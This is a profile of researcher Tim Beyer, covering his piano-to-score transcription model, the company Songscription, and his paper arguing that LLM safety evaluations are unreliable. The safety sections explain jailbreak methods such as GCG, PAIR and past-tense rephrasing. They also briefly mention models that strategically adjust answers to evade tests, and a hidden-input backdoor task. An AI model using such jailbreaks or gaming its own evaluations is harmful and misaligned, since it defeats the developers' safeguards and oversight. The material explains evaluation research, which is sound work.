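# Tim Beyer: career and research on measuring the safety of language models

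## Tim Beyer's education, research group and field

Tim Beyer is a doctoral researcher in machine learning at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He studies how to measure the safety of large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and other researchers test how well the refusals hold up. In most of his work on LLMs, Beyer examines whether those tests can be trusted. He presents his view most broadly in a position paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, in which Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that noise in current tests can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper for 2026.

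### Education and doctoral work

Beyer took both degrees at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). According to the university's staff page *Tim Beyer*, he studied mechanical engineering for his bachelor's degree from 2017 to 2021, then took a master's in Robotics, Cognition, Intelligence from 2021 to 2024. He held scholarships from the Foundation of German Business (Stiftung der Deutschen Wirtschaft) and the State of Bavaria's Max Weber Programme.

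He then joined Stephan Günnemann's Data Analytics and Machine Learning group as a doctoral researcher. His start date is not easy to find publicly, but the group's site had a page for him by 18 January 2025, so he probably arrived in 2024 or in the first weeks of 2025. The Technical University of Munich still listed him as a member in August 2026. He does not seem to have a personal website, and a search found no recorded talks, though the conference pages for his papers may have one.

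When the staff page went up, it listed only one publication, *End-to-end Piano Performance-MIDI to Score Conversion with Transformers* (Beyer and Dai, 2024), which is about turning piano performances into sheet music. Beyer also co-founded a music company, Songscription. His LLM papers start in 2025, and nothing in his published record explains the change of subject. ML Anthology's publication list *Beyer, Tim* has a workshop paper from 2025 and a full paper from 2026, both at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The position paper first appeared between them, in March 2025.

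### The Munich group and its collaborators

Günnemann is Professor of Data Analytics and Machine Learning at TUM. His main interest, according to MCML's *Research Group Stephan Günnemann*, is making machine learning reliable enough for safe use. According to TUM, the group's two core directions are the robustness and reliability of learning, and data whose parts depend on one another, such as networks and sequences. The group started studying language models fairly recently. For years its robustness work was mostly about graphs, which are networks of nodes and links, such as scientific papers and the citations between them.

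The problem the group studied there is close to the one Beyer works on. Real data is noisy and people can tamper with it. The Technical University of Munich's central example is that slight, deliberate changes to an input can dramatically change a model's output. In a citation network, an attacker might add a few false links to make a model assign a paper to the wrong field. Daniel Zügner, Amir Akbarnejad and Günnemann won the best research paper award at the data-mining conference KDD in 2018 for a paper on such attacks.

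From 2019 the group also published certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change below a stated size can alter a model's prediction. A certificate covers every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks that researchers tried. Such proofs are hard to get for chatbots, whose inputs and outputs are open-ended text, so LLM researchers mostly have to test models by attacking them, which makes them much more dependent on the quality of their experiments.

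Two of Beyer's regular co-authors have a background in certificates. Jan Schuchardt, who worked with him on the 2025 workshop paper, studies methods that provably guarantee robustness and privacy for graphs and other structured data. Yan Scholten is a co-author of the ICLR 2026 paper, and his staff page at the Technical University of Munich lists his interests as robust machine learning and machine learning on graphs. Simon Geisler, a co-author of the position paper, had worked on the robustness of graph models since at least 2020. He was still a member of the group in May 2025, but by July 2026 the university had moved him to its list of alumni.

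Leo Schwinn is the collaborator whose earlier work is closest to Beyer's present subject. He and Günnemann co-authored the workshop paper, the position paper and the ICLR 2026 paper. Schwinn is a lecturer at TUM. He has a doctorate from the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, worked at Robert Bosch on robust computer vision for self-driving cars, and announced in November 2023 that he was joining Günnemann's group as a postdoctoral researcher. During his doctorate he did an internship at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, and Mila's profile page *Leo Schwinn* lists him as an independent visiting researcher. His contact there is Gauthier Gidel, a professor, according to Munich NLP's talk announcement *Adversarial Threats and defenses in LLMs*. Gidel and Sophie Xhonneux, who is also at Mila, are the position paper's two Montreal co-authors.

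Günnemann also edited *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* with Pavel Laskov, Emil Lupu and Vera Rimmer. It is the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

Public money funded at least part of the research. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), an ICLR 2026 paper, acknowledges support from the Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence, a German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) programme sponsored by the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. Schwinn separately thanks the German Research Foundation for a grant. The programme has a school in Munich, run jointly by TUM and LMU, the city's other large university, which admitted Scholten in 2023. But the acknowledgment covers the paper as a whole without naming a school, and Beyer's staff page doesn't mention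 admission, so these sources don't establish that he held a fellowship himself.

### How a safety test works

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to explain how to make pancakes, and a tester wants to know how easily someone could still get a recipe out of it. Real tests use requests for things like phishing emails instead.

The tester starts with a dataset, a fixed list of, for example, 100 requests that the model should refuse, such as "How do I make pancakes?" and "How much milk do I need for 200 grams of flour?" If the tester simply asks, the model refuses nearly all of them.

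So the tester attacks the model, rewriting or adding to a request in the hope that the model will answer it after all. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. People can write jailbreaks by hand, for example by asking for a scene in a play where a grandmother recites her recipe, but researchers often use a program to search for them. One common kind of program changes a few tokens of the prompt, keeps the change if it makes a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable, and repeats this many times. Attacking a system to find its weak points is called red-teaming, and using a program to search for the attacks is called automated red-teaming.

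Then the model answers the altered request. At each position in the answer, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the tester has to decide how to pick one. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so a prompt yields one fixed answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a refusal the first time and a recipe the second. If a prompt produces a recipe one time in twenty, a test with greedy decoding may well record only a refusal, while a user who keeps pressing "try again" will probably get the recipe before long.

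Testing several attacks on several models soon produces thousands of answers, so researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model that classifies another model's answers as harmful or not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains an answer judged harmful. If the judge flags the answers to 30 of the 100 pancake requests, the ASR is 30%.

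Any mistake by the judge affects that figure. For example, an answer that opens with "Sure, here is my recipe" but calls for two clouds and a cup of moonlight is harmless, yet the judge may flag it as harmful because it looks like compliance. This is a false positive. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers contain a real recipe, and the judge catches 9 of those but also flags one in ten of the 90 harmless answers. It flags 18 answers in total, so the tester reports an ASR of 18% when the true rate is 10%. With only 2 real recipes, the same judge would flag about 12 answers, six times the true number. An error rate that seems tolerable on a weak model can therefore account for most of the reported ASR on a well-defended one, where an accurate number would be most useful.

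The tester wants to measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone picks inputs to make it fail. A low ASR is evidence of robustness, but a model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero and be useless. So researchers also check for overrefusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. An example is a chatbot that will not explain how to clean a frying pan because frying pans come up in pancake recipes.

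In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues look for sources of error in each of the procedure's four stages (dataset, attack, response generation and judging).

### Why robustness researchers distrust weak tests

A successful attack proves that a model can fail, and anyone can check the input that caused the failure. Much less can be concluded when an attack fails, because the attack success rate (ASR) is low whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. Researchers in image recognition learned this from their own mistakes, and several of Beyer's co-authors cite that experience as a warning.

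An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The standard way to find such a change is to follow the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Many researchers proposed defences and reported experiments in which these attacks no longer worked.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They disrupted the gradients that attacks use to find small changes that fool the classifier, but such changes still existed.

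Rounding is a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it makes no progress. As a result, the defence appears very robust in the experiment. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, then use that gradient to find a harmful change large enough to survive the rounding.

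Athalye, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each type of obfuscation and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. They kept to each original paper's threat model, meaning its assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change. Nine papers from one conference is a small sample, but all of them had passed peer review at a leading venue, where reviewers had seen experiments that made the defences look strong. Robustness researchers concluded that anyone who proposes a defence should also try seriously to break it with an attack built for it, since the failure of old attacks is little evidence that the next one will fail.

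Schwinn was applying this lesson to language models before Beyer published on them. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, he and his co-authors blame faulty evaluations for a long record of overestimated defences, and use a newly proposed LLM defence to show how easily this can happen again. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to the field's incentives. They argue that researchers pursued better scores on target metrics and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation, which led to many improvised defences that later tests showed to be flawed and that added little measurable progress. They warn that LLM research risks repeating this pattern.

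LLMs may be the harder case. In the image experiments, it was clear whether an attack had worked, because the classifier's label was either right or wrong. When a better attack came along, the correction was quick and hard to dispute. With a chatbot, a stronger attack fixes only part of the problem, because the answer still has to be classified as harmful or harmless, and the LLM judge that usually does this can be wrong. Schwinn and his co-authors published their paper in February 2025. Four of them (Schwinn, Xhonneux, Gidel and Günnemann) also co-wrote Beyer's position paper, which came out a month later.

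## Piano transcription and the company Songscription

Beyer's research began in computer vision. During his master's degree, Beyer and Dai (2022), in *Weakly-Supervised End-to-End CAD Retrieval to Scan Objects*, worked on replacing the objects in a 3D scan of a room with clean computer models. A depth camera captures a chair with noise and missing parts, so their program searches a database of CAD models (3D computer designs) for the one most like it. Earlier programs learned from pairs of scanned objects and models that people had matched by hand. Beyer and Dai trained theirs without such pairs, by automatically comparing shapes and rendered pictures. It picked a correct model for 48% of scanned objects, compared with 43% for the best earlier method, which used the pairs. For kinds of object absent from its training data, it was correct only 11% of the time, compared with 4% for the best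 alternative.

His co-author, Angela Dai of TUM, specialises in this area and was the first author of ScanNet, the collection of room scans that they tested on. She is also the only co-author of his piano paper, and a European Research Council grant called SpatialSem partly funded that work. It isn't clear from the papers how they divided the work. Music was a new field for them, and Andrew McLeod gave them feedback on a draft through a mentoring programme for newcomers to ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval. Both projects train a model with human labels that take less work to produce than those earlier methods needed.

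### Why a MIDI file is not a score

A digital piano can record a performance as MIDI, a list of which keys the pianist pressed, when, for how long and how hard. A computer can play the file back, but turning it into sheet music that a musician can read requires working out the beats, the bars and much else.

A note that lasts half a second in the file is a quarter note at 120 quarter notes a minute, but an eighth note at 60. Pianists speed up and slow down all the time, so a program has to infer the beat and the note values together, because each depends on the other. It also has to determine which hand plays each note, and whether twelve fast alternating notes should be written out in full or as a single note with a trill sign.

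The best earlier system was a chain of separate components with many hand-made rules. It used hidden Markov models, which estimated where each note belonged in the bar from the imprecise timing of the pianist's keystrokes. The strongest deep learning system tracked the beat instead, but it assumed steadier timing than real pianists have. Other systems labelled the performed notes one by one, which only works if every performed note matches exactly one written note, and this isn't the case with trills and wrong notes.

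### How the model works

Beyer and Dai treated the task as translation. Their program reads the notes of a performance and writes a new list of score notes, which can be longer or shorter. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in LLMs. Its encoder processes up to 512 performance notes at a time. Its decoder produces the score note by note, using the encoder's output and the notes it has already produced. The model has no separate step for finding the beat. Murgul and Heizmann (2025), in *Beat and Downbeat Tracking in Performance MIDI*, describe it as estimating the beat implicitly.

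A transformer processes music as a sequence of tokens, which becomes very long if every property of every note has its own token. Beyer and Dai used compound tokens, which put all of a note's properties into a single step. An input note has four properties: pitch, time since the previous note, duration and force. An output note has eleven, including its position in the bar, its written length, its hand and whether it has a trill. Compound tokens cut the sequence length from 12,954 with an earlier encoding of sheet music to 3,697, a factor of 3.5.

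To see how much detail this lost, they converted real scores into tokens and back again. An existing compound scheme gave sequences of the same length but had an error rate of 17.5% on note durations, compared with 3.7% for theirs. The size of the time steps probably explains part of the difference. Earlier systems often divided time into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, which cannot exactly represent a triplet (three notes in the time of two). Steps of one twenty-fourth avoid this problem because 24 is divisible by three. With these steps, 98.6% of the notes in the dataset were represented accurately, compared with 85.4% for powers of two.

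Beyer and Dai used ASAP, a public collection of classical piano performances with matching scores. They dropped 100 of its 1,067 performances because of poor alignment or corrupted data. ASAP marks where each beat falls in a performance, which takes much less work than matching every note, and their method needed only this level of detail. They also used 58,646 public-domain scores that had no matching performances. For these, the encoder received only the pitches and the model had to reconstruct the rhythm and notation.

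They decided against MAPS, a dataset that earlier researchers had used, because its supposed performances were made from scores and their timing was still regular enough to reveal part of the answer. They kept one piece by each composer out of the training data and tested the model on all 59 performances of these 14 pieces.

A decoder is normally trained with the correct preceding notes, but in use it has only its own output, including any mistakes. Beyer and Dai hid 75% of the preceding tokens during training on the paired data, so the model learned to depend on them less. They used greedy decoding to produce the finished scores because it worked better than the alternatives.

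### Results on classical music

The main measure was MUSTER, a set of transcription error rates covering wrong pitches, missing notes, extra notes, note start times, and note durations. Beyer and Dai's model averaged 11.30% across the five. The best earlier system, the chain of hidden Markov models, averaged 13.95%, though the test slightly favored it because some of its components had been trained on pieces in the test. The notation programs Finale and MuseScore averaged 20.64% and 23.35%.

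Most of the improvement was in rhythm. The new model's error rate for start times was 15.55%, compared with 22.58% for the hidden Markov system. However, wrong pitches rose from 2.11% to 3.11%, and missing notes from 6.47% to 7.56%. The older systems copy the pitches from the input, so they have little chance to get them wrong, whereas the new model generates every note itself. According to Beyer and Dai, many of the missing notes belong to trills that the model marked with a symbol but the reference score writes out in full.

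To their knowledge, it was also the first system to predict ornaments and similar marks from a performance. It did not predict them very well, scoring 55 out of 100 for trills, 28 for grace notes and 18 for staccato dots. Trills make up only 0.15% of notes, so the model had few examples of them to learn from.

Beyer and Dai then ran an ablation study, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time to see how much it mattered. The average error was at least 23.55% with older recurrent networks in place of the transformer, and 35.30% without data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the music. Leaving out only the copies in other keys gave 15.16%, and using steps of one thirty-second for durations gave 14.88%. Both of these error rates are worse than the hidden Markov system's, so using a transformer was not enough by itself to beat that system.

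Adding 10,000 scores without performances to a set of 100 paired performances brought almost as much improvement as expanding the set to 822 paired performances. Beyer and Dai expected further gains from larger datasets.

### How the model did on other music

The stated limits are mostly about scope. The training music was mainly classical piano by European composers, and the model does not explicitly predict key signatures, time signatures or tempo marks. One ISMIR reviewer was concerned that the work relied on a single labelled dataset and asked for a test on another. Beyer and Dai replied that they knew of no other public dataset with both kinds of file, and pointed to sample transcriptions of music from other genres. Those samples could show that the model produced sensible transcriptions of such music, but not how often it made mistakes.

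Two years later, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested the model properly in *DuET*, comparing it with their own system and several older ones on ASAP and on Gangqinpu, a new collection of mostly popular piano music. The table gives the average MUSTER error in per cent, so lower is better.

| System | ASAP (classical) | Gangqinpu (mostly popular) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural beat tracking | 28.04 | 11.98 |
| MuseScore | 23.35 | 12.48 |
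| Hidden Markov models (classical version) | 13.95 | 6.56 |
| Beyer and Dai | 11.30 | 8.65 |
| DuET, by Zeng and Wang | 11.22 | 3.64 |

The reviewer had a point, because on popular music Beyer and Dai's model does worse than the hidden Markov system it had beaten on classical music. DuET's large lead there is partly due to training on the same collection, which Zeng and Wang compiled. But that doesn't explain why the older system also beat Beyer and Dai's model, even in its classical version. On ASAP, DuET improves on their 2024 result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

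Zeng, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Score Content and Performance Style for Joint Piano Rendering and Transcription*, adopted Beyer and Dai's way of representing scores for a model that also generates expressive performances from scores. They report an error of 12.48% on ASAP for their model and 14.10% for Beyer and Dai's. The published figure for Beyer and Dai's model is 11.30%, slightly better than theirs, and Zeng and Wang used that figure a year later in the DuET comparison.

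There is also some doubt about how informative the MUSTER average is. In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined eight programs that turn audio into MIDI with three that turn MIDI into scores, including Beyer and Dai's model. They measured how closely the notation matched a reference score and, separately, how closely its playback matched the original recording. In one Beethoven excerpt, a combination with Beyer and Dai's model came much closer to the printed score than one with MuseScore (an error of 49.3 against 98.1), but its playback was further from the recording.

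Wang and colleagues also found that the MUSTER average correlated fairly well with listeners' playback preferences (0.79) but poorly with notation similarity (0.38). Beyer and Dai had taken MUSTER's rhythm scores as a good indicator of how clear the notation looks. The comparison included only three MIDI-to-score programs, too few to settle the question, but the MUSTER average is probably a weaker guide to readable notation than it seemed in 2024.

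### From the paper to a company

Andrew Carlins, Songscription's chief executive, describes how the company began in *About Us*. He, Katie Baker and Alex Alvarado Barahona met in a Stanford class on building a music education start-up. They spoke to hundreds of musicians and teachers, many of whom struggled to find sheet music for the songs they wanted to play. While looking for a solution, they found Beyer's paper and asked him to join. Carlins jokes that they may have had to sneak into ISMIR 2024 in San Francisco to persuade him. They incorporated the company in December 2024.

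Carlins credits the paper with a way to turn audio into sheet music, but the paper's model starts from MIDI, so a product that accepts recordings needs another model first. According to the company's description in the MIDI Association's *Songscription AI*, one of its two core models converts audio of a single instrument into MIDI, and the other converts MIDI into readable sheet music. The second does the same job as the paper's model, but it is not publicly known whether they are the same model. Songscription calls its transformer architecture proprietary and announced at launch that it had trained on data from professional artists, so it has probably at least retrained the model.

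The company and its investors name Beyer as a co-founder but don't give his job title. It's unclear how he divided his time between Songscription and his doctorate, which began at about the same time.

The service launched on 26 June 2025, according to Product Hunt's *Songscription.ai* (2025). The company then reported more than 3,000 users and 20,000 transcriptions. A day later, Reach Capital's *Investing in Songscription, the Shazam for Sheet Music* (2025) reported growth of 60% a month with no marketing spending, though Reach Capital had invested in the company.

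That November the company announced a $5 million funding round, as Magnetic Magazine's *Songscription secures $5M to push AI music transcription forward* (2025) reported. Reach Capital led the round, as it had the previous one, and the former Guns N' Roses guitarist Ron "Bumblefoot" Thal also invested. By then the company claimed more than 150,000 users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Songscription raises $5M in funding*. If both user counts measure the same thing, the number more than doubled every month, well above 60% monthly growth.

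Songscription said its training material came from the public domain and from agreements with artists and music businesses, and that it was working with publishers to get more. It planned to spend the money on more instruments, on arrangements that suit a player's level, and eventually on live feedback for people practising.

### Accuracy claims and a sceptical review

At launch the company claimed "industry-leading transcription accuracy" but gave no error rate. MusicRadar's *Humans will be doing all the serious music transcription* reports that Ethan Hein, who teaches transcription at New York University, tried the service on more than a dozen recordings, from Bach to Björk. He found the pitches very accurate, including grace notes and complex chords, but the rhythm unreliable.

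The program transcribed Beethoven's "Für Elise" almost correctly, but placed everything an eighth note late. Patsy Cline's "Crazy" is in regular 4/4, but the program wrote one bar each of 3/4, 4/4 and 11/8, then continued in 6/4. It skipped whole bars of a Bach prelude. Hein called the service a remarkable tech demo, but thought correcting its output would take more work than transcribing the music by hand.

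This fits the paper's results, where the model's error was about 3% for pitch but 16% for when notes start and 24% for how long they last. Still, Hein mostly uploaded audio, so some of the mistakes may have come from the model that processes the recording rather than the one that produces the score. He also tested an early version, in which every instrument except piano was still in beta and the feature for arranging a whole track for solo piano was at an even earlier stage.

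The company has since added support for saxophone, drums and vocals, and a mode that writes a separate part for each instrument in a mixed recording. As of December 2026, Songscription describes its transcription as "incredibly accurate" for single instruments, particularly piano, and warns that some parts of a dense mix may need cleaning up.

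## The argument that LLM safety evaluations are unreliable

Tim Beyer wrote *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* with Sophie Xhonneux, Simon Geisler, Gauthier Gidel, Leo Schwinn and Stephan Günnemann. They assume that jailbreaks work, but argue that published results are sometimes not accurate enough to show which attack is stronger or which model is safer.

They divide a safety test into three stages: the dataset, the algorithms for attack and defence, and the evaluation, which covers both generating an answer and judging it. The ICML 2026 version keeps the thesis and three stages of the March 2025 original, and adds a discussion of data leakage and a section on researchers' incentives.

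### Small and inconsistent datasets

The usual jailbreak datasets hold only about 100 to 500 harmful prompts. JailbreakBench has 100, StrongREJECT has 313 and HarmBench has 400. Beyer and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The observed success rate is 50%, but another 150 prompts of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different rate. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

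Comparing two attacks is harder, because both rates are uncertain. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose one attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts and another on 60, which is 50% against 40%. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.50 × 0.50 / 150 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 150) ≈ 1.75

A ten-point lead on 150 prompts could be chance, because z is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the same rates on 500 prompts, z is about 3.2, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

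This formula treats the two results as independent samples. Researchers often run both attacks on the same prompts, which allows a paired test. This test uses only the prompts where the outcomes differ and can usually detect a smaller difference. But it requires the result for every prompt, which a reader can't recover from two published percentages.

Many researchers don't use the whole dataset. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the prompts were chosen. The ones with 40 and 100 prompts include evaluations from earlier papers led by Xhonneux and Geisler, so the criticism covers some of the group's own work. Using fewer prompts saves computing time for one paper, but anyone comparing a new method with it has to rerun the older methods on a matching selection, which takes a lot of computation. GCG, a widely used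 automated attack, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for a single prompt at its default settings.

More prompts wouldn't fix leakage, which happens when a public test prompt ends up in a model's training data. The model may then learn to refuse that prompt without becoming safer in general. The first version of the paper already described a related problem, where developers train a defence against the same target phrases that attacks aim for. R2D2, a defence trained against GCG, held up relatively well against other attacks that aim for those phrases, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends on them much less.

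The datasets for overrefusal have their own weaknesses. XSTest has good prompts, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?", but only 250 harmless ones. A larger collection includes a request for help writing a phishing-like email, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Some developers would want their model to refuse that, so a refusal isn't clearly a mistake. Beyer and colleagues think these weaknesses are fairly easy to fix, because an overrefusal test needs only one answer per prompt and no attack. They suggest extending XSTest or adopting 1,306 similar prompts from a dataset called CoCoNot.

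They are less confident about how to test other languages, and say they have no clear solution. Almost all the prompts are short, single messages in English, although safety training in one language doesn't reliably carry over to others. Tests in more languages require writers who speak them and judges that work in them.

### Differences in implementation

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and report quite different results. Beyer and colleagues showed this by running GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. They varied the chat template (the formatting placed around a user's message), the model's numerical precision, and the characters the attack could use. The success rate ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and was 0.47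 without one.

The 14-point range is larger than the ten-point lead in the calculation above. The paper describes the success rate on the lower-precision model as 14% lower, but that comparison also changes the chat template. Lowering the precision alone reduced the rate by six points, from 0.77 to 0.71. The table in the paper's first version has no error margins, even though the paper recommends them, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

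Some mistakes are also hard to notice. On an older model, Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced the attack's success rate by 28%. Such a mistake causes no error message, and the token is invisible in the printed answer, so a researcher could easily mistake the lower success rate for robustness.

Attacks also differ in how much computing time or how many queries they use. Researchers usually report one setting, typically the one with the highest success rate their computing resources allow. GCG looks slow in many comparisons because people run it with its default number of steps, though it reaches substantial success rates with far fewer. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to compare attacks either with the same computing time or number of queries, or at the same success rate.

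Shared software could remove many of these differences, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench both provide some. In the six authors' experience, researchers still write their own code because the shared tools are inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn. Maintaining them also earns little academic credit. By the time of the ICML version, Beyer had worked on one such toolbox, AdversariaLLM.

### Disagreement between judges

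The paper's largest experiment compares two popular LLM judges, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks against 25 models, using 300 HarmBench prompts, and had both judges classify 5,269,564 answers.

StrongREJECT's judge has a stricter definition of a successful jailbreak, and it consistently gave lower attack success rates. The gap between the judges varied, with differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. Because the gap isn't constant, the choice of judge can change how attacks and models rank, including which model appears safer.

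The six authors had no human labels for these answers. They reason that when two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, but this assumes a single correct definition of harm. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the judges using different definitions. All the answers also came from greedy decoding, which the authors call unrealistic elsewhere in the paper.

A smaller case study does include human judgments. OpenAI researchers had compared their model o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Beyer and colleagues tested whether the results on public datasets were statistically significant.

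| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on harmful prompts, automatic judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Safe on harmful prompts, human check | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| No overrefusal on harmless prompts | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The automatic judge rated o1 clearly safer than Claude, by almost nine points. When people checked the answers, the gap shrank to two points, which could easily be chance, because the judge had underestimated Claude's safety by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5. The difference in overrefusal was not significant either, so the public data don't establish that o1 was better on both measures. OpenAI's conclusion could still be right, since it also had larger internal datasets and a paired test might have found a significant difference. But this is the paper's best evidence, because it shows that a judge's bias changed the conclusion of a real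 comparison.

False positives distort results most when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless answers, and the model never gives a harmful one. With one try per request, a tester would report a success rate of about 1%. With 100 tries per request, and one flagged answer counting as success, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the tester would report that the attack worked on most requests. This calculation, which is also not in the paper, assumes that the judge's errors are independent. Because a model often repeats similar answers, the false success rate would probably grow more slowly in practice, but it would still rise with more tries.

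### What the paper recommends

Besides larger datasets and no arbitrary subsampling, Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to:

- report the uncertainty of their results, and document details such as chat templates and precision
- report safety and overrefusal together for every defence
- use more than one judge, and check some answers by hand (about 100, for example) for any new attack or defence
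- sample several answers to a prompt instead of relying on greedy decoding
- keep attacks that get one try separate from attacks that get many

The easiest of these may well be the most useful. Error margins take almost no computation, and one person can read 100 answers in a day. In the comparison of o1 and Claude, a human check alone reversed the conclusion.

The paper also separates the question of how to make a model follow its developer's values from the question of which values the developer should choose. The six authors address only the first, and acknowledge that developers could use the same techniques for censorship. They conclude that a test dataset should include only content that most or all developers prohibit. AdvBench, for example, contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, so a developer who chooses to permit such answers gets a worse score.

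This makes comparisons fairer, but the test still depends on value judgments. Someone has to decide which prohibitions are common enough to include, and the judge needs a definition of harm. A good score would show that a model follows widely shared rules under attack, but it wouldn't show whether those rules are good.

### Objections to the argument

Beyer and colleagues set out several opposing views themselves. One is that attacks on LLMs can need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so requiring thousands of prompts would exclude many university groups. A small dataset is also enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 48 of 50 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate still starts at 86%, which is high enough to show that the defence has failed without testing 500 prompts.

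They also cite a study in which 100 carefully selected questions gave a reliable estimate of a model's score on MMLU, a knowledge test with over 15,000 questions. These points weaken the call for larger datasets, but they don't help much when comparing two defences whose scores are a few points apart. The paper suggests that new datasets come with a small predefined subset, which is a sensible compromise because even if most groups ran only that subset, they would be using the same prompts.

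Another view, which is probably correct, is that imperfect judges are the only practical way to grade so many answers and that researchers keep improving them. This does little to weaken the thesis, because the paper accepts the use of automatic judges and recommends that researchers check them.

A more radical objection is that researchers should spend less effort on testing answers and more on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Some experiments suggest that models can adjust their answers strategically when they have a reason to, and even a perfect judge would not detect this. If this is right, tests of a model's answers are even less reliable than the paper claims, and there is less reason to put so much work into repairing them.

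The last and most serious objection is that other fields have advanced quickly with flawed metrics. Image generation improved enormously while researchers were criticising its standard measure for disagreeing with human perception, and new ideas about LLM robustness keep appearing. The paper shows that noise can make comparisons misleading, but it doesn't measure how much the noise has slowed progress. The claim that bad evaluations slow the field therefore rests mostly on the earlier history of image robustness research.

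That history is still relevant because a defence that doesn't work looks the same as one that does until someone finds the right attack. Researchers therefore depend on the test much more than they do with image generators, where anyone can see that a new model makes better pictures even if the metric is poor. The claim that current evaluations can't settle close comparisons is well supported, but the claim about slower progress is plausible but unproven.

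### Two related position papers

Two other groups had published similar complaints in February 2025. One of them, Schwinn and colleagues, also asks for standardised and reproducible tests, but disagrees with Beyer and colleagues about datasets. Beyer and colleagues want larger, more varied datasets that are closer to real conversations. Schwinn and colleagues recommend narrow, simple ones, such as explicit instructions to use slurs, because a program can detect a slur much more reliably than it can judge harm in general.

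They also propose tasks that need no judge. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a certain hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could measure how close each algorithm comes to finding it.

A narrow task is better for finding out whether one search algorithm beats another, but it is a poor guide to how a deployed chatbot will behave. For example, people discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get past the safeguards of most leading models, which the automatic attacks of the time had missed. Schwinn and colleagues accept this objection to their own position. They call their approach complementary to broader testing and promised to review their arguments a year or more after publication.

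The other paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is more pessimistic. It argues that security problems have become harder to define and solve, as well as harder to measure. Better statistics can't fix two of these difficulties. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and an attacker can type anything, whereas image researchers could limit how much each pixel changed.

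They also warn that if a defence filters its answers with a model similar to the judge, it will score almost perfectly, even in cases where the judge is wrong. If a developer used the judge itself as the filter, the defence would get a perfect safety score by definition. Using several judges, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, would make this problem less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state whether they aim to expose a real-world weakness or advance scientific understanding. They accept vague definitions for the first purpose if the danger is clear. For the second, they prefer small, well-defined problems, as Schwinn and colleagues do. In 2025, Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress. They changed this to "may be failing" in the ICML 2026 version, which they renamed *Adversarial ML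 for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Schwinn and colleagues describe that work as independent of their own, so it is better corroboration than the agreement between the two Munich papers, which have mostly the same authors.

### Testing practice in 2026

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of LLM evaluation and safety and found no broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently to the leading models. Organisations still differed in their judges, their assumptions about attackers and the number of tries they allowed. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

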